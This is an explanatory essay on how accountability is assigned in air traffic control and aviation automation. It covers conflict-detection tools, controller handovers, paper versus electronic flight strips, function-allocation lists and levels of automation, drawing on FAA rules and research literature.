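# How accountability is built into the working procedures of safety-critical automated systems

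## What does accountability mean in an automated operation?

Accountability is the duty of an identified person or organisation to explain and justify an action, or a failure to act, and to bear the consequences. Aviation has long placed that duty on pilots, air traffic controllers, airlines and the bodies that license them. Computers do a growing share of the work, such as holding aircraft on course, metering fuel to the engines and predicting which flights will come too close together. An inquiry cannot hold a computer to account, so the people who design and run these systems must decide in advance who will answer for the work it does. They do this through procedures, displays, records and tests. Air traffic control shows this well because controllers make small, separate decisions, most of which leave a record.

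### One climb

The pilot of an airliner cruising at 33,000 feet over the United States radios the sector controller to ask to climb to 35,000, where the ride may be smoother. A sector is a block of airspace that one controller or a small team manages. The controller has to preserve separation, the minimum distance between aircraft, which here is 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically.

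The controller has the En Route Decision Support Tool beside the radar picture. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) provides this software in its control centres. The FAA handbook's *Chapter 13. Decision Support Tools* lists the inputs to each prediction as flight plans, forecast winds, aircraft performance and radar tracks. The software uses these to project each flight forward and check for conflicts. The controller enters the climb as a trial plan to test the new altitude before telling the pilot anything. A red alert would mean a predicted distance of 5 nautical miles or less between two aircraft, and a yellow alert would mean between 5 and about 12, according to the FAA glossary entry reprinted in Angle of Attack's *Aircraft Conflict*.

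No alert appears, so under the handbook controllers should make every effort to grant the request, unless it would probably cause trouble in another sector. The controller issues a clearance, an authorisation to proceed under stated conditions. The pilot reads it back and climbs, and the sector team enters the new altitude in the computer.

This exchange involves more people than the two on the radio. The FAA's *Section 10. Team Position Responsibilities* describes a radar controller, who talks to the aircraft, and a radar associate (the planner, in European usage), who works ahead on the traffic and coordinates with neighbouring sectors. A coordinator and a flight-data assistant may join them, and a supervisor runs the room. They all work for the air navigation service provider, which in the United Kingdom is NATS. The pilot in command works for an operator, usually an airline, which decides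 whether the flight takes place. Regulators license the people and approve the organisations. In the United States the FAA is both regulator and provider, while Britain separates the two roles.

Anyone on that list would say that the controller cleared the aircraft. But the controller relied on a calculation that nobody in the room performed, and describing what each party contributed requires several words that people use almost interchangeably in everyday speech.

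Authority is the permission and practical power to take or change an action. The controller had authority over the clearance. The pilot had some too, since a pilot may refuse a clearance that would compromise safety. In an emergency, the pilot in command may depart from the rules but must be ready to explain the decision afterwards. Blanks, Cook and colleagues (2023) point out in *Roles and Responsibilities for Operational Control in the Age of Increasingly Autonomous Flight*, a white paper for the standards body ASTM, that American rules give this emergency power to the pilot in command and withhold it from the airline. The software had no authority over the climb and could only display a coloured alert on a screen.

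Responsibility is the duty to carry out a task or secure an outcome. The sector team was responsible for keeping aircraft separated, and for how they used the tool. The FAA requires the team to scan for alerts, evaluate each one and act as early as practical. Controllers may not substitute a predicted position for the radar position, or a predicted altitude for the one the aircraft transmits. If the wind forecast is missing, the team may keep using the tool "with appropriate recognition" that its output may be worse. The rule doesn't specify how much to discount the predictions, so the team must judge that themselves and explain their decision if they discount them too little.

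Human oversight is the work assigned to people of monitoring an automated system and intervening to reduce its risks. During the climb, this meant reading the tool's result, comparing it with the radar and deciding whether to go ahead. This work is harder when the tool gives no alert, because the controller has nothing specific to evaluate and a conflict the software has missed looks the same as no conflict.

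Suppose an error goes unnoticed and two aircraft pass 3 miles apart at the same height, but nobody is hurt. The controller will still have to account for the clearance. That account depends on traceability, the ability to follow an outcome back through records to the decisions, people, data and software versions behind it. Voice and computer recordings contain most of this information, and the FAA requires controllers to write down any control information that neither captures. Liability, however, may never arise. *The Viability of Digital Flight, Part 1* (Lacher, Wing and colleagues, 2025), a NASA study of how aircraft might keep themselves apart without controllers, defines liability as the legal obligation to pay a claim for injury or damage. Courts settle it under the law of civil wrongs, outside the aviation regulations.

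### Answering to a forum

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, defines accountability as a relation between an actor, such as a controller, and a forum to which the actor must explain and defend his or her conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens wanted to find out whether the institutions of the European Union were accountable, but he complained that the word, as commonly used, resembled "a dustbin filled with good intentions", so he narrowed its meaning. His later paper, *Two Concepts of Accountability*, separates this mechanism from accountability as a virtue, the quality people have in mind when they praise an official for being accountable. A conscientious controller can have the virtue even if nobody can question him or her, but the mechanism requires a forum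 that can.

An accountability relation usually has three stages. In the near miss, the controller first tells the supervisor what happened and why the climb seemed safe. The supervisor then asks questions, such as whether the wind forecast was current and whether the radar showed the other aircraft. Finally, the supervisor judges the controller's conduct, and retraining may follow. Licensed staff answer to the regulator as well as their employer, and other forums, including courts, may open their own proceedings. Some forums can only make recommendations. Bovens gives the example of ombudsmen, who expose a failing and leave it to parliament to press for a remedy. Accident investigators are in much the same position.

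Bovens includes possible consequences in his definition of accountability. Without them, he argues, an actor merely provides information. The consequences need not be imposed, and they can be informal, such as a damaged reputation. Lacher and colleagues say that accountability in aviation serves to improve safety and is "not about punitive actions", though they accept that regulators may take enforcement action and that a certificate may be at stake. The difference is mostly one of emphasis, but it matters to the person giving the account, who may speak less freely when the forum trying to learn from a mistake can also end a career.

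The definition also implies that transparency is not enough, because publishing information obliges nobody in particular to read it, question it or judge it. Deborah Johnson, an ethicist of technology, similarly argues that public debate on algorithms dwells on their opacity and neglects accountability as a social practice, with actors, forums and shared norms. A complete log of the conflict-detection software would be valuable evidence about the climb, but accountability would still require someone obliged to explain the log and someone else entitled to judge the explanation inadequate.

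Some accountability relations in aviation are unwritten. Lacher and colleagues call accountability explicit when law, regulation or a formal agreement gives one party the authority to hold another to account, and implicit when it rests on training, custom or a social contract among peers. For example, the pilot is explicitly accountable to the controller for complying with a clearance, while the controller is only implicitly accountable to the pilot for not issuing burdensome ones. Implicit accountability looks weak by Bovens's test, since a pilot has little power to judge a controller, but it can become stronger if the pilot complains to the regulator, a forum that has such power.

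### Work that colleagues can read

Sociologists of work use "accountable" in another sense, which applies long before any inquiry. Koschmann (2019), in *Tracing the Seminal Notion of Accountability Across the Garfinkelian Œuvre*, traces it to the opening pages of Harold Garfinkel's *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (1967). Ethnomethodology is the study of how people make their actions intelligible to one another. Garfinkel sometimes wrote the word as "account-able" and explained it as "observable-reportable". Work is accountable in this sense when competent colleagues can see what someone is doing and could say what it is. For example, an air traffic controller can tell that a colleague who is pointing and scribbling is handling an aircraft's climb, while an outsider would see only the gestures. Neyland (2016), in *Bearing Account-able Witness to the Ethical Algorithmic System*, adds that making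 sense of an action takes the same skill as taking part in it competently.

Around 1990, sociologists sat with the sector teams at the London air traffic control centre to help software engineers design a new display. Their account, *Designing with Ethnography*, describes a paper strip for every flight. When controllers told a pilot to climb, they wrote the instruction on the strip, then the pilot's acknowledgement, then the arrival at the new level. Different members of the team used different coloured pens. A colleague could therefore see at a glance what the aircraft was doing and who had dealt with it, without interrupting anyone.

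Screens can support accountability by showing whether a required step has been done. On the FAA's tool, a coloured code marks a flight whose altitude is unusual for its direction, and controllers may remove the code only after completing the necessary coordination by telephone. A planner who sees that the code is gone can assume the call has been made.

Software that performs calculations is harder to follow than a colleague who writes things down. In *Technomethodology*, Button and Dourish (1996) proposed that computer systems should continuously give accounts of what they are actually doing, so that users can adapt as they work. This goes against the engineering habit of hiding complexity behind a simple interface. The conflict alert shows why the proposal has some merit. Under the glossary's thresholds, no alert appears whether the nearest aircraft will pass at 13 miles or at 60, so a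 controller who sees only that there is no alert cannot tell whether the aircraft will pass fairly close or at a comfortable distance.

Accountability in Bovens's sense is retrospective and may involve complete outsiders, while in Garfinkel's sense it is continuous and belongs to insiders. Neyland found that each can inform the other when studying a video surveillance system for an airport and a railway. Its software flagged luggage as abandoned when a bag and its owner stayed a set distance apart for a set time. Neyland observed how engineers and operators made sense of such rules, and reported to an ethics board that could ask questions. Connecting the two kinds of accountability proved difficult. Air traffic control has an advantage here because investigators often read the same marks that a team used to follow its own work, but it keeps this advantage only if new software also leaves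 marks.

### What may pass to a machine

In the climb, the software advised a person, who made the decision. Lacher and colleagues consider a much harder case, a proposed way of flying in which software keeps aircraft apart with no pilot or controller as backup. They accept that such a system can hold responsibility and authority, meaning that an organisation assigns it the task and the power to act. But they write that accountability "must ultimately reside with humans either individually or collectively", and a company or agency counts as a collective.

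They take their definitions from ASTM, whose earlier white paper was more tentative. In it, Blanks and colleagues wrote that "it seems logical" for accountability to rest only with people and their organisations, but listed the matter among the questions still to consider. Airlines often send aircraft to outside firms for maintenance and remain accountable for ensuring that the work is done properly. Blanks and colleagues argued by analogy that an airline also remains accountable when it hands a decision to software.

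The analogy fits the airline but not the software. A repair shop can be an actor in Bovens's sense because it employs people who can explain the work, and it answers to the regulator as well as to its customer. A program can print a reason for its output, but it has no licence or reputation to lose, and an inquiry that "judged" it would only be deciding what its makers or users should do next. NASA's position is therefore best understood as a rule for allocating accountability that excludes the software and leaves the choice among the other candidates open. Blanks and colleagues lean towards the operator, which buys, configures and maintains the automation and writes the procedures for it, but they ask whether the developer should be accountable instead. Lacher and colleagues also expect accountability to move from pilots and controllers towards operating companies.

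How far people can fairly be held accountable depends on whether they could have changed the result. A pilot who engages an autopilot delegates authority to it but must keep watching and can take back control at any moment, so the pilot remains accountable for the course flown. Modern jet engines have a digital system that sets the fuel flow with no manual override, and if it fails, the engine fails. A pilot cannot sensibly be held accountable for that system's moment-to-moment adjustments. Lacher and colleagues conclude that, in general, people should be held accountable at the point where they could affect the outcome. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when nobody seems to have been in that position. The controller in the climb was in that position, and could always have refused or delayed the request.

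### From requirement to review

This works only if someone has divided the job beforehand. For a flight under air traffic control, Lacher and colleagues make the controller accountable for a clearance that keeps aircraft safely apart, the pilot for complying with it, maintenance staff for equipment that can carry it out, and the operator for hiring and training. They distrust shared accountability. They see it as a sign that nobody has broken a function down far enough, and it can lead to confusion or scapegoating.

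The sector team shares responsibility for the outcome, but many of its actions are assigned to a particular person, so it is less of a counterexample than it looks. According to the FAA, "There are no absolute divisions of responsibilities" within the team, and "ensure separation" is listed first among the duties of both the radar controller and the radar associate. Yet radar controllers must ensure that the computer entries are complete for the clearances they themselves issue or receive. The radar associate must also record the radar controller's instructions when aware of them. That condition is sensible, but the two colleagues might give an inquiry different answers about whether the associate was aware.

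A chain of documents links such duties to the general demand for safety. It starts with a requirement, for example that losing the conflict-detection tool must not leave a sector without flight information. The FAA's *Section 6. En Route Decision Support Tool (EDST)* turns this requirement into procedure. Each control centre must have a local directive with a checklist of actions, roles and responsibilities for an unplanned outage, and sectors must go back to posting paper strips unless that directive permits otherwise. If recovering the system would automatically clear the tool's data from a display, the operations manager must approve that step. The strips and recordings then serve as the record.

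Review is the last step in the chain of accountability, and it can extend beyond the controller. Aviation organisations run safety management systems, organisation-wide arrangements for finding risks and checking that the controls on them work. Lacher and colleagues give the case of an aircraft upset by the turbulent wake of another. The controller answers for having applied the correct separation distance. The people who set that distance answer for whether it was safe, and the review should examine how they arrived at it. The regulator answers to Congress. FAA executives testify there after accidents and major disruptions, and in 2020, after the fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, Congress changed how the agency certifies aircraft.

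## How does everyday air traffic control show who decided what?

Controllers leave a record of nearly every decision they make, mainly for each other. A colleague at the same desk needs to know what height a pilot has agreed to fly, and so does whoever takes over the desk next.

### One flight, one strip

In October 1997 an Air France Boeing 737 flying from Bordeaux to Orly airport in Paris crossed sector UX, which belonged to the Athis Mons control centre near Orly. *Is Paper Safer?* (Mackay, 1999) reproduces the paper strip the controllers used to track the flight. The strip records their decisions but not the conversation around them. The rules of the air prescribe much of that conversation, and the British version, published by the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), is a fair guide to current practice.

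Before the aircraft reached UX, controllers in the previous sector had to agree with those in UX how it would arrive, for instance at what height. Controllers call this agreement a coordination. Planners make it by telephone or through the computer, and for routine traffic a standing agreement can replace the call. The sending sector must then deliver the aircraft at the agreed height, and the receiving sector must keep room for it. When planners at Athis Mons telephoned, they deliberately spoke both to the colleague on the line and to the radar controller sitting beside them, who would have to act on the agreement.

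Under the CAA's *SERA.8015 Air traffic control clearances*, a controller who hasn't coordinated the whole route may clear an aircraft only to a point where they can reasonably expect the next unit to accept it.

The previous sector then told the pilot to change frequency and call UX. Radio contact and control don't have to move at the same moment. A pilot may already be talking to the next controller while the aircraft is still in the first one's airspace, where the next controller normally can't turn it or change its height without asking the first. Both sectors can see the aircraft on radar, but its position alone doesn't show what they have agreed.

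The crew had requested 31,000 feet, which controllers write as flight level 310. A slash on the strip shows that the controller authorised this level and the pilot agreed to it. Later the controller cleared the aircraft down to 25,000 feet. Controllers must base clearances on the known traffic, and pilots must say so if they find a clearance unsatisfactory. Under the FAA's *Air Traffic Control* (2026), the main rulebook for American controllers, a reply such as "We will try" does not count as acceptance.

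The pilot has to read back every instruction about height, heading or speed, and every clearance to enter or cross a runway. The controller must listen and correct any mistake immediately. If the crew of the 737 had read back 24,000 feet, the controller would have replied "NEGATIVE I SAY AGAIN", the wording in the CAA's *SERA.14075 Exchange of communications*, followed by the right level. A wrong readback is the pilot's mistake, but if the controller lets it pass, the controller has made one too, and the voice recording will show both. Other pilots on the frequency can also hear the exchange.

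A controller can stay silent after a correct readback, but a controller who wasn't listening would be silent too. The FAA has US Army controllers confirm every altitude readback aloud, which removes the doubt but adds radio traffic. Text messages can't be misheard, though other pilots can't listen in on them. The CAA asks for no spoken readback of text messages unless the air navigation service provider does.

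The controller also recorded the descent on the strip by changing 310 to 250, drawing a downward arrow as a reminder that the aircraft was descending, and underlining the new level. Mackay describes this underlining as the legal record of the agreement between controller and pilot. A "V" over one beacon shows that the controller let the pilot fly straight there, skipping two others. Direct routes save time but cut across other traffic, so the mark records a judgement about safety and efficiency that anyone at the desk could see and question. The strip is less useful for reconstructing the flight itself, because the times printed beside the beacons are estimates.

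Finally, the controller had circled the code for Orly to make aircraft about to descend towards the airport easy to spot in the column. Controllers in the next sector had to accept the 737 through another coordination, and they would work from their own strip. Centres that handle high-altitude traffic print a new strip for each working position, so an investigator tracing the whole flight would have needed to collect several. In control towers, a single strip follows the aircraft, and controllers pass it, or occasionally throw it, from desk to desk.

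### Handing over the desk

Controllers hand over their positions several times in a shift while aircraft are still flying. At Athis Mons, they worked at most two hours before a break. The FAA's *Chapter 2. Administration of Facilities* requires each open position to have exactly one certified controller signed on and responsible for it at any time, so the log has to record when responsibility passed from one controller to the next.

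The FAA calls this handover a position relief briefing, and its 2026 rulebook sets out four stages. First, the incoming controller previews the position by working through a checklist, reading the status displays, listening to the radio and matching the traffic to the flight information. The outgoing controller then explains anything abnormal, along with the weather, the traffic and which aircraft are in radio contact, and must answer every question completely. In the third stage, the incoming controller states or otherwise indicates that they have assumed responsibility, and the outgoing controller releases the position and mentally notes the time. Finally, the outgoing controller stays to look for anything the briefing missed, checks whether the incoming controller needs help, and signs them on as of the time noted.

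Responsibility passes to the incoming controller at the third stage. A clearance issued just before then is the outgoing controller's decision, even if the pilot acts on it afterwards. The time in the log comes from someone's memory, so a recording of the briefing would be better evidence when a clearance was issued close to the handover. The FAA wants facilities to record these briefings wherever practicable.

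The outgoing and incoming controllers are equally responsible for making the briefing complete and accurate. The FAA has divided this duty between them, so it differs from the kind of shared duty that Lacher and colleagues distrust. The outgoing controller must give a full and accurate briefing, and the incoming controller must make sure that a briefing takes place and be totally satisfied with it. If the outgoing controller forgets to mention an aircraft, investigators can ask separately why that controller didn't mention it and why the incoming controller didn't ask.

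Managers write a checklist for each position and review it every year. Traffic comes last, with its own list of easily overlooked items, including aircraft that the controller has handed off but are still in the airspace, aircraft with permission to depart that haven't taken off, and agreements with other positions. In each case a controller has made a commitment that someone taking over the position could miss by looking only at the radar.

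The FAA's reason for all this is that people often forget relevant information or cover it incompletely, and that relying on memory causes major problems. SKYbrary's *Hand-over/take-over of operational positions* (2022), an entry in an online library of aviation safety, reports that several European providers raised concerns about safety occurrences during handovers, and that a request for good checklists followed. One checklist in SKYbrary's *Handover/Takeover of Operational ATC Working Positions/Responses* uses the acronym PRAWNS, for pressure, roles, airports, weather, non-standard information and strips.

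The FAA's *Standard Operating Practice (SOP) for the Transfer of Position Responsibility* (2014) required the incoming controller to follow a checklist during the preview. In July 2026 the FAA added a rule that both controllers must "reference" the checklist during the briefing. The FAA's *Explanation of Changes* describes this as a duty to display the checklist during all phases. A duty to display the checklist is easier to enforce, because a supervisor can see whether it is on display but not whether anyone is consulting it.

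Handovers at Athis Mons were much quicker. Mackay saw incoming radar controllers look over the strips and the radar, perhaps ask about an annotation, and start directing traffic, usually within a minute. The colleague they had relieved stayed nearby for about five minutes in case of a problem. The incoming controllers started without a full picture of the traffic and built one from the strips as they worked.

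### What the strips did

The sociologists who sat with the London sector teams around 1990, among them John Hughes, David Randall, Dan Shapiro and Richard Harper, had also concentrated on the strips. *Multiple Representations of Information*, a summary of their fieldwork, describes 16 groups of desks, each with two controllers, two assistants and a sector chief who could see and overhear one another. The teams had to reconcile the strips with the radar. *Public Artefact*, another summary, reports that they arranged the strips in order of height and moved them from left to right as the aircraft crossed the airspace. According to a third, *Artifact as an Audit Trail*, the team recorded its changes on the same strip as the original plan, so a later reader could see both.

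Mackay followed one team at Athis Mons for four months, including nights and weekends. She and her colleagues took detailed notes on more than 100 hours of work, almost 50 of them on video, and then visited seven other control rooms in France and the Netherlands. She had wanted to help French controllers move from paper to computers, but became convinced that nobody knew enough about the paper strips to get rid of them safely.

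Paper flight strips were useful partly because they were physical objects. Controllers held a strip in hand if they meant to deal with it next, or slid it sideways in its holder to mark a conflict. They also shared the strips as a display, so two controllers could write on different strips at the same time, each aware of what the other was doing. A planner with a problem for the radar controller could put the strip at the edge of that person's view or, if it was urgent, on top of the board. When a busy sector split in two, whoever picked up a strip became responsible for that aircraft, and everyone present understood this without discussion.

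The prototypes Mackay examined would have changed this. Their designers gave each controller separate tasks, which makes it easier to say who is responsible but reduces the overlap that lets colleagues catch each other's mistakes. Many engineers also wanted controllers to type in what they had written by hand, so that the computer could predict conflicts more accurately. French controllers objected to becoming "input devices" for a system of unknown benefit. Mackay explains that they had some power to refuse because, after an accident, "computers do not go to jail, controllers do."

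The strips were a less reliable record than their legal status suggests. Some senior controllers wrote very little, and often caught up just before the next team arrived, so their marks don't show when they made a decision. Teams used different symbols for the same instruction. Mackay also saw controllers cut their writing to a minimum when traffic became difficult, which is when a full record would be most useful to an inquiry. Earlier French research, which she cites, had found that controllers wrote more as traffic increased, so the pattern isn't certain. Strips could also go missing. One busy student put a strip in his pocket and then spent several uncomfortable seconds looking for it, though the radar would still have shown the aircraft.

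Removing paper strips from a control room didn't necessarily stop controllers from using paper. At Maastricht, which was reputed to have abolished strips, controllers ignored the electronic ones on their screens because these rearranged themselves automatically. Instead, they took notes on pads made from the backs of old strips. At Amsterdam's approach centre, Mackay's host said that controllers never wrote on strips any more, but about 80 per cent of the 50 or so used strips he or she let Mackay take had writing on them. The Maastricht notes are more worrying for accountability, because a colleague would have found a private pad harder to follow than a strip with standard marks in a shared rack.

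### Was paper safer?

Mackay declined to give a single answer. There was already some evidence that controllers could manage without strips. *Air Traffic Controllers Operate Successfully Without Flight Progress Strips in Study* (Koenig, 1996) found no difference in performance or perceived workload in a simulation. But controllers without strips spent more time watching the radar display, called up more flight-plan information and took longer to grant pilots' requests.

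Other researchers asked what an electronic replacement for paper flight strips would have to do. For *When and Why Do Controllers Mark Flight Progress Strips?*, Durso, Batsakes and colleagues collected about 220 hours of observations at five American centres. Controllers there thought the important marks helped them remember and communicate. Berndtsson and Normark (1999) studied the Copenhagen centre in *The Coordinative Functions of Flight Strips* and concluded that computerisation could succeed if it preserved the ways strips helped people coordinate.

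The best test of these predictions comes from Prestwick in Scotland, where NATS introduced electronic strips in 2012 and had to withdraw them temporarily, partly because of controllers' workload. *Using workload data to manage the deployment of change* (Turley and Janes, 2015), by two human-factors specialists at NATS, reports that the company had collected more than 18,000 workload ratings from controllers during live operations over 18 months. NATS had also begun asking about situation awareness, meaning how well controllers could keep track of current traffic and anticipate what would happen next. At similar levels of workload, controllers reported unsatisfactory awareness more often with electronic strips than with paper.

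The simulations before the launch had missed some of the difficulty. For example, they left out the telephone calls that interrupt a planner, and heavy traffic felt lighter in the simulator than it would have in the control room.

NATS redesigned the system with a core group of controllers. Planners could now coordinate electronically, and the software filled in initial levels and carried forward headings and speeds from the previous sector. When the electronic strips returned, supervisors kept workload low to moderate, and a second team maintained paper strips in case controllers had to switch back. Controllers rated their awareness as good or better 90 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent in the baseline. NATS gradually allowed more traffic, removed the paper team after a few months, and eventually handled as much traffic as before.

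This result supports Mackay's warning about sudden change, but not the stronger claim that paper is inherently safer. Controllers said the first version was worse than paper, but the second was good enough to replace paper. The comparison favours the new system, because NATS was limiting workload when it collected the 90 per cent figure. The ratings also measure how well controllers felt they were keeping up. A count of how often aircraft came too close together would be more direct evidence of safety.

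Electronic strips have since become normal in much of Europe. NATS was moving its London Terminal Control room to them in 2017 (*Replacing paper strips with digital*). *From Paper Flight Strips to Digital Strip Systems* (Huber, Gramlich and Grundgeiger, 2020) reports that electronic strips have replaced paper in Europe's lower-airspace centres. The study found both similarities and differences in how controllers work, whereas earlier fieldworkers had expected a radical change. Controllers documented their decisions faster than with paper, but the radio still took up much of their attention, and they still combined what they heard with cues scattered over several displays, sometimes going beyond the standard procedure.

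Paper flight strips have lasted longer in some places. In *Back to the Future*, Domogala (2024) describes finding a stand selling strips and plastic holders among the digital tools at an air traffic control trade show in Geneva. According to AVweb's *Electronic Flight Strips Introduced at DCA Tower*, the tower at Washington's Reagan National Airport switched to electronic strips at about the time American accident investigators reported on a midair collision nearby. The investigators' recommendations covered controller workload and information sharing.

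One of the improvements at Prestwick also weakens accountability. On paper, a level in a controller's handwriting showed that somebody had thought about it at least long enough to write it. When software fills in the level, the strip looks the same whether or not anyone has checked it. A computer can log entries far more precisely than a pen can, but it can't log a check that a controller makes without entering anything. Designers could require controllers to confirm each value, but that would bring back some of the work NATS removed to make the system usable.

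### Relying on colleagues and tools

For *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, Procter and Rouncefield (2026) observed two British operations rooms and interviewed controllers about how much they rely on each other and on their equipment. Their work is part of Project Bluebird, a partnership in which NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute are researching AI for air traffic control.

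Controllers in Britain work in watches, groups that share shifts over a long period. With an experienced colleague whose style they know, they leave more unsaid when they coordinate, and they take shortcuts that move aircraft through the sector faster and with less fuel. With a newcomer or someone they don't know, they are more formal and state their intentions explicitly. They still trust that the newcomer is competent, because they trust the training and the validation process, which qualifies a controller to work a particular sector. They also keep track of how busy their colleagues are and adapt to it.

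These habits make the work efficient, but they may make it harder for an outsider to follow. Two people who have worked together for years understand each other's shortcuts. Investigators may find less on the recording than they would if the two had been strangers, and will have to ask them what they understood each other to mean.

Controllers are more guarded with tools. They couldn't manage today's traffic without software such as conflict detection, but they learn from experience and from colleagues which unusual cases it handles badly. They are trained never to rely on tools alone for a decision. When in doubt, they compare one tool's output with another's, using what they know about how each works. But the conflict detection that Procter and Rouncefield describe works from the clearances that controllers have issued, so if someone enters a clearance wrongly, a second tool that uses the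 same entry will repeat the mistake. The radar picture or the pilot's readback would be a better check.

Procter and Rouncefield give no figures for how often controllers make such comparisons or what they catch, and the full account of the study is still to come. The study is still useful evidence that controllers adjust their trust from case to case. The authors expect that controllers will need to do the same with AI agents, whether an agent recommends actions or controls the sector under a person's supervision. They want interfaces that help controllers judge in real time how far to trust an agent, so that controllers don't have to do all the adapting. They also worry that controllers who supervise an agent will lose skills they no longer use. British controllers must already spend at least 14 hours a month controlling traffic to keep their validation, and the authors suggest that supervisors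 continue hands-on work and rotate between roles.

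## How is authority divided between people and machines?

Before a controller can supervise software that directs air traffic, somebody has to decide which tasks to give the software. Psychologists have advised on that decision since the early days of radar control. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (1951), Paul Fitts and nine colleagues planned a research programme for the American government board developing the country's future system. They also listed what people do better than machines and what machines do better.

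### Fitts's lists

Fitts's group thought people were better at detecting faint lights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from long experience, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. They thought machines were better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly, doing routine work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively, and doing many things at once. A designer who uses these lists to divide the work gives each function to whichever side does it better.

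The method fails because automating one function changes the others. Software can project dozens of flight paths at once, so under the lists it gets the job of finding conflicts. But *Towards Human-Automation Teamwork in Shared En-Route Air Traffic Control* (De Rooij, Tisza and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which controllers who were left only to solve conflicts lost awareness of the traffic and chose less efficient solutions. Critics use the term "substitution myth" for the belief that a machine can take over a task without changing anything else.

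The lists also date quickly, as machines gain abilities that only people had in 1951. Anyone who follows them must keep moving work to the machine, which leaves the person with leftover tasks that nobody designed as a job. The lists don't help settle who should answer for a function once a machine performs it.

Fitts came to agree with some of this, and in 1962 he called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading". Others have since defended the lists, notably de Winter and Dodou (2011). *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* treats the lists as a scientific theory that predicts, simply and fairly accurately, which functions engineers automate. That may be right, but it doesn't justify the method, and de Winter and Dodou themselves say the theory isn't meant to guide engineering decisions.

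They make a better case for the rest of the 1951 report. It urged "great caution" in assuming that people could monitor complex machines and take over when the machines broke down, and it predicted that pilots who relied on automatic landing would lose their skill at landing by hand. The foreword acknowledged that some readers would probably dispute that people are extremely poor monitors, and it recommended experiments to settle the matter.

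### Four functions, ten levels

In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens separated four functions that designers can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A tool can therefore be highly automated in one function and manual in another.

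The best-known scale, developed by Sheridan, covers the choice of action. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) later set out a version with ten levels. At level 1 the computer offers no help. It offers every option at level 2, a few at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a set time. From level 7 upwards the computer acts without asking. It informs the person afterwards in every case at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if its own program calls for it at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the person completely.

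The FAA's conflict-detection tool is highly automated for the first two functions. It is at level 1 for choosing an action, because controllers must think of a remedy themselves before they can test it as a trial plan. They also carry out the action, by speaking to the pilot.

A conflict-resolution tool uses the same information but also proposes a remedy, such as turning one aircraft 10 degrees to the right. If the controller reads the proposal and gives the instruction by radio, the tool is at level 4. If the tool sends the instruction to the cockpit as a text message after the controller clicks to approve, it is at level 5. If it sends the message unless the controller objects within, say, 30 seconds, it is at level 6.

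An inquiry would find different evidence at each of these levels. A spoken instruction shows that the controller took in the proposal well enough to repeat it. A click shows that the controller approved the proposal, but not how much thought they gave it. At level 6, a controller who agreed with the proposal would leave the same record as one who was looking at another part of the screen.

The scales help designers describe a tool, but they don't determine which level to choose. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens suggested considering first how a level of automation would affect the person's workload, awareness and skill, and then how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of its mistakes would be. Organisations have since drawn up their own scales, including one for AI from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA).

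### How far to automate

In the NASA report *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, Billings (1991) based his approach to design on the axiom that the human operator would continue to bear ultimate responsibility for the safety of a flight. American regulations give the pilot in command almost unlimited authority to meet that responsibility, but Billings thought legal authority was not enough.

He argued that pilots must take an active part in the flight to stay in command, whether they fly the aircraft themselves or manage the systems that do. They need a continuous flow of information about its progress, and they must be able to monitor the automation, which can fail in unexpected ways. The automation must behave predictably so that pilots can recognise a failure. It should also monitor the pilots, because people fail too. This mutual checking works only if the pilots know what the automation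 is set to do and the automation has information about what the pilots intend.

Billings also wanted automation to be "accountable", meaning that it could explain its decisions to pilots on request. This is close to what Button and Dourish proposed, but it isn't accountability in Bovens's sense. Billings saw that explanations might come too late when an aircraft was about to hit a mountain or another aircraft. In such cases pilots need the reasons beforehand, through training or an early warning. Collision-avoidance systems, for example, alert pilots to nearby traffic before instructing them to climb or descend.

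Billings also thought automation should be subordinate. Except in situations defined in advance, it should not take command, and pilots should be able to countermand it easily. The McDonnell Douglas MD-11, then entering service, challenged this principle because its computers rearranged the aircraft's systems after certain failures without waiting for the crew. Pilots could look up what had happened and return to manual control, though the procedures didn't encourage them to. Pilots of highly automated aircraft were already asking, "What's it doing now?", and Billings worried that as such functions multiplied, pilots would lose track of them and with it some of their real authority.

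The National Research Council panel took up Billings's idea of human-centred automation for air traffic control and set limits on how far automation should go. It recommended extensive automation for gathering and presenting information. It also accepted high levels of automated decision-making when the result was predictable and the risk was low, as when a computer hands an aircraft off to the next controller. A clearance is less predictable because the pilot may misunderstand it or be unable to comply. For such decisions, the panel advised going no further than level 4, at which the computer suggests a single option. It also advised that controllers carry out these suggestions by hand or by voice, to encourage them to review each action first.

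The panel allowed for automation above the limit if the design prevented controllers from losing vigilance, awareness, skill and teamwork, and if they could still recover from a failure. It reasoned that safety depends on the gap between how long controllers have to restore safe distances between aircraft after the automation fails and how long they need. Automation lets more aircraft into the same airspace, which shortens the time available. It also leaves controllers less practiced and less aware of the traffic, so they need longer to respond.

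The panel said that its curve for the time needed was hypothetical, and acknowledged that nobody knew how fast controllers' skills would fade. Better software would make failures rarer, but it would also give controllers less practice in handling them. The panel therefore recommended that recovery should not depend on skills likely to degrade. This recommendation is hard to reconcile with treating the controller as the universal backup.

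The panel also opposed shifting authority between controllers and pilots. Under proposals known as "free flight", pilots would have chosen their own routes and, in some versions, kept themselves apart from other traffic, with controllers stepping in when necessary. The panel preferred to keep authority on the ground, where everyone would know who had it.

### When one party acts and another answers

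In the 1980s David Woods, an American researcher on how people work with machines, described a "double bind" in which someone is responsible for an outcome but lacks the effective authority to control it. A controller with a resolution tool could end up in this position without any change in the rules. The controller is expected to catch the tool's bad suggestions and follow its good ones, but may have neither the time nor the information to tell them apart.

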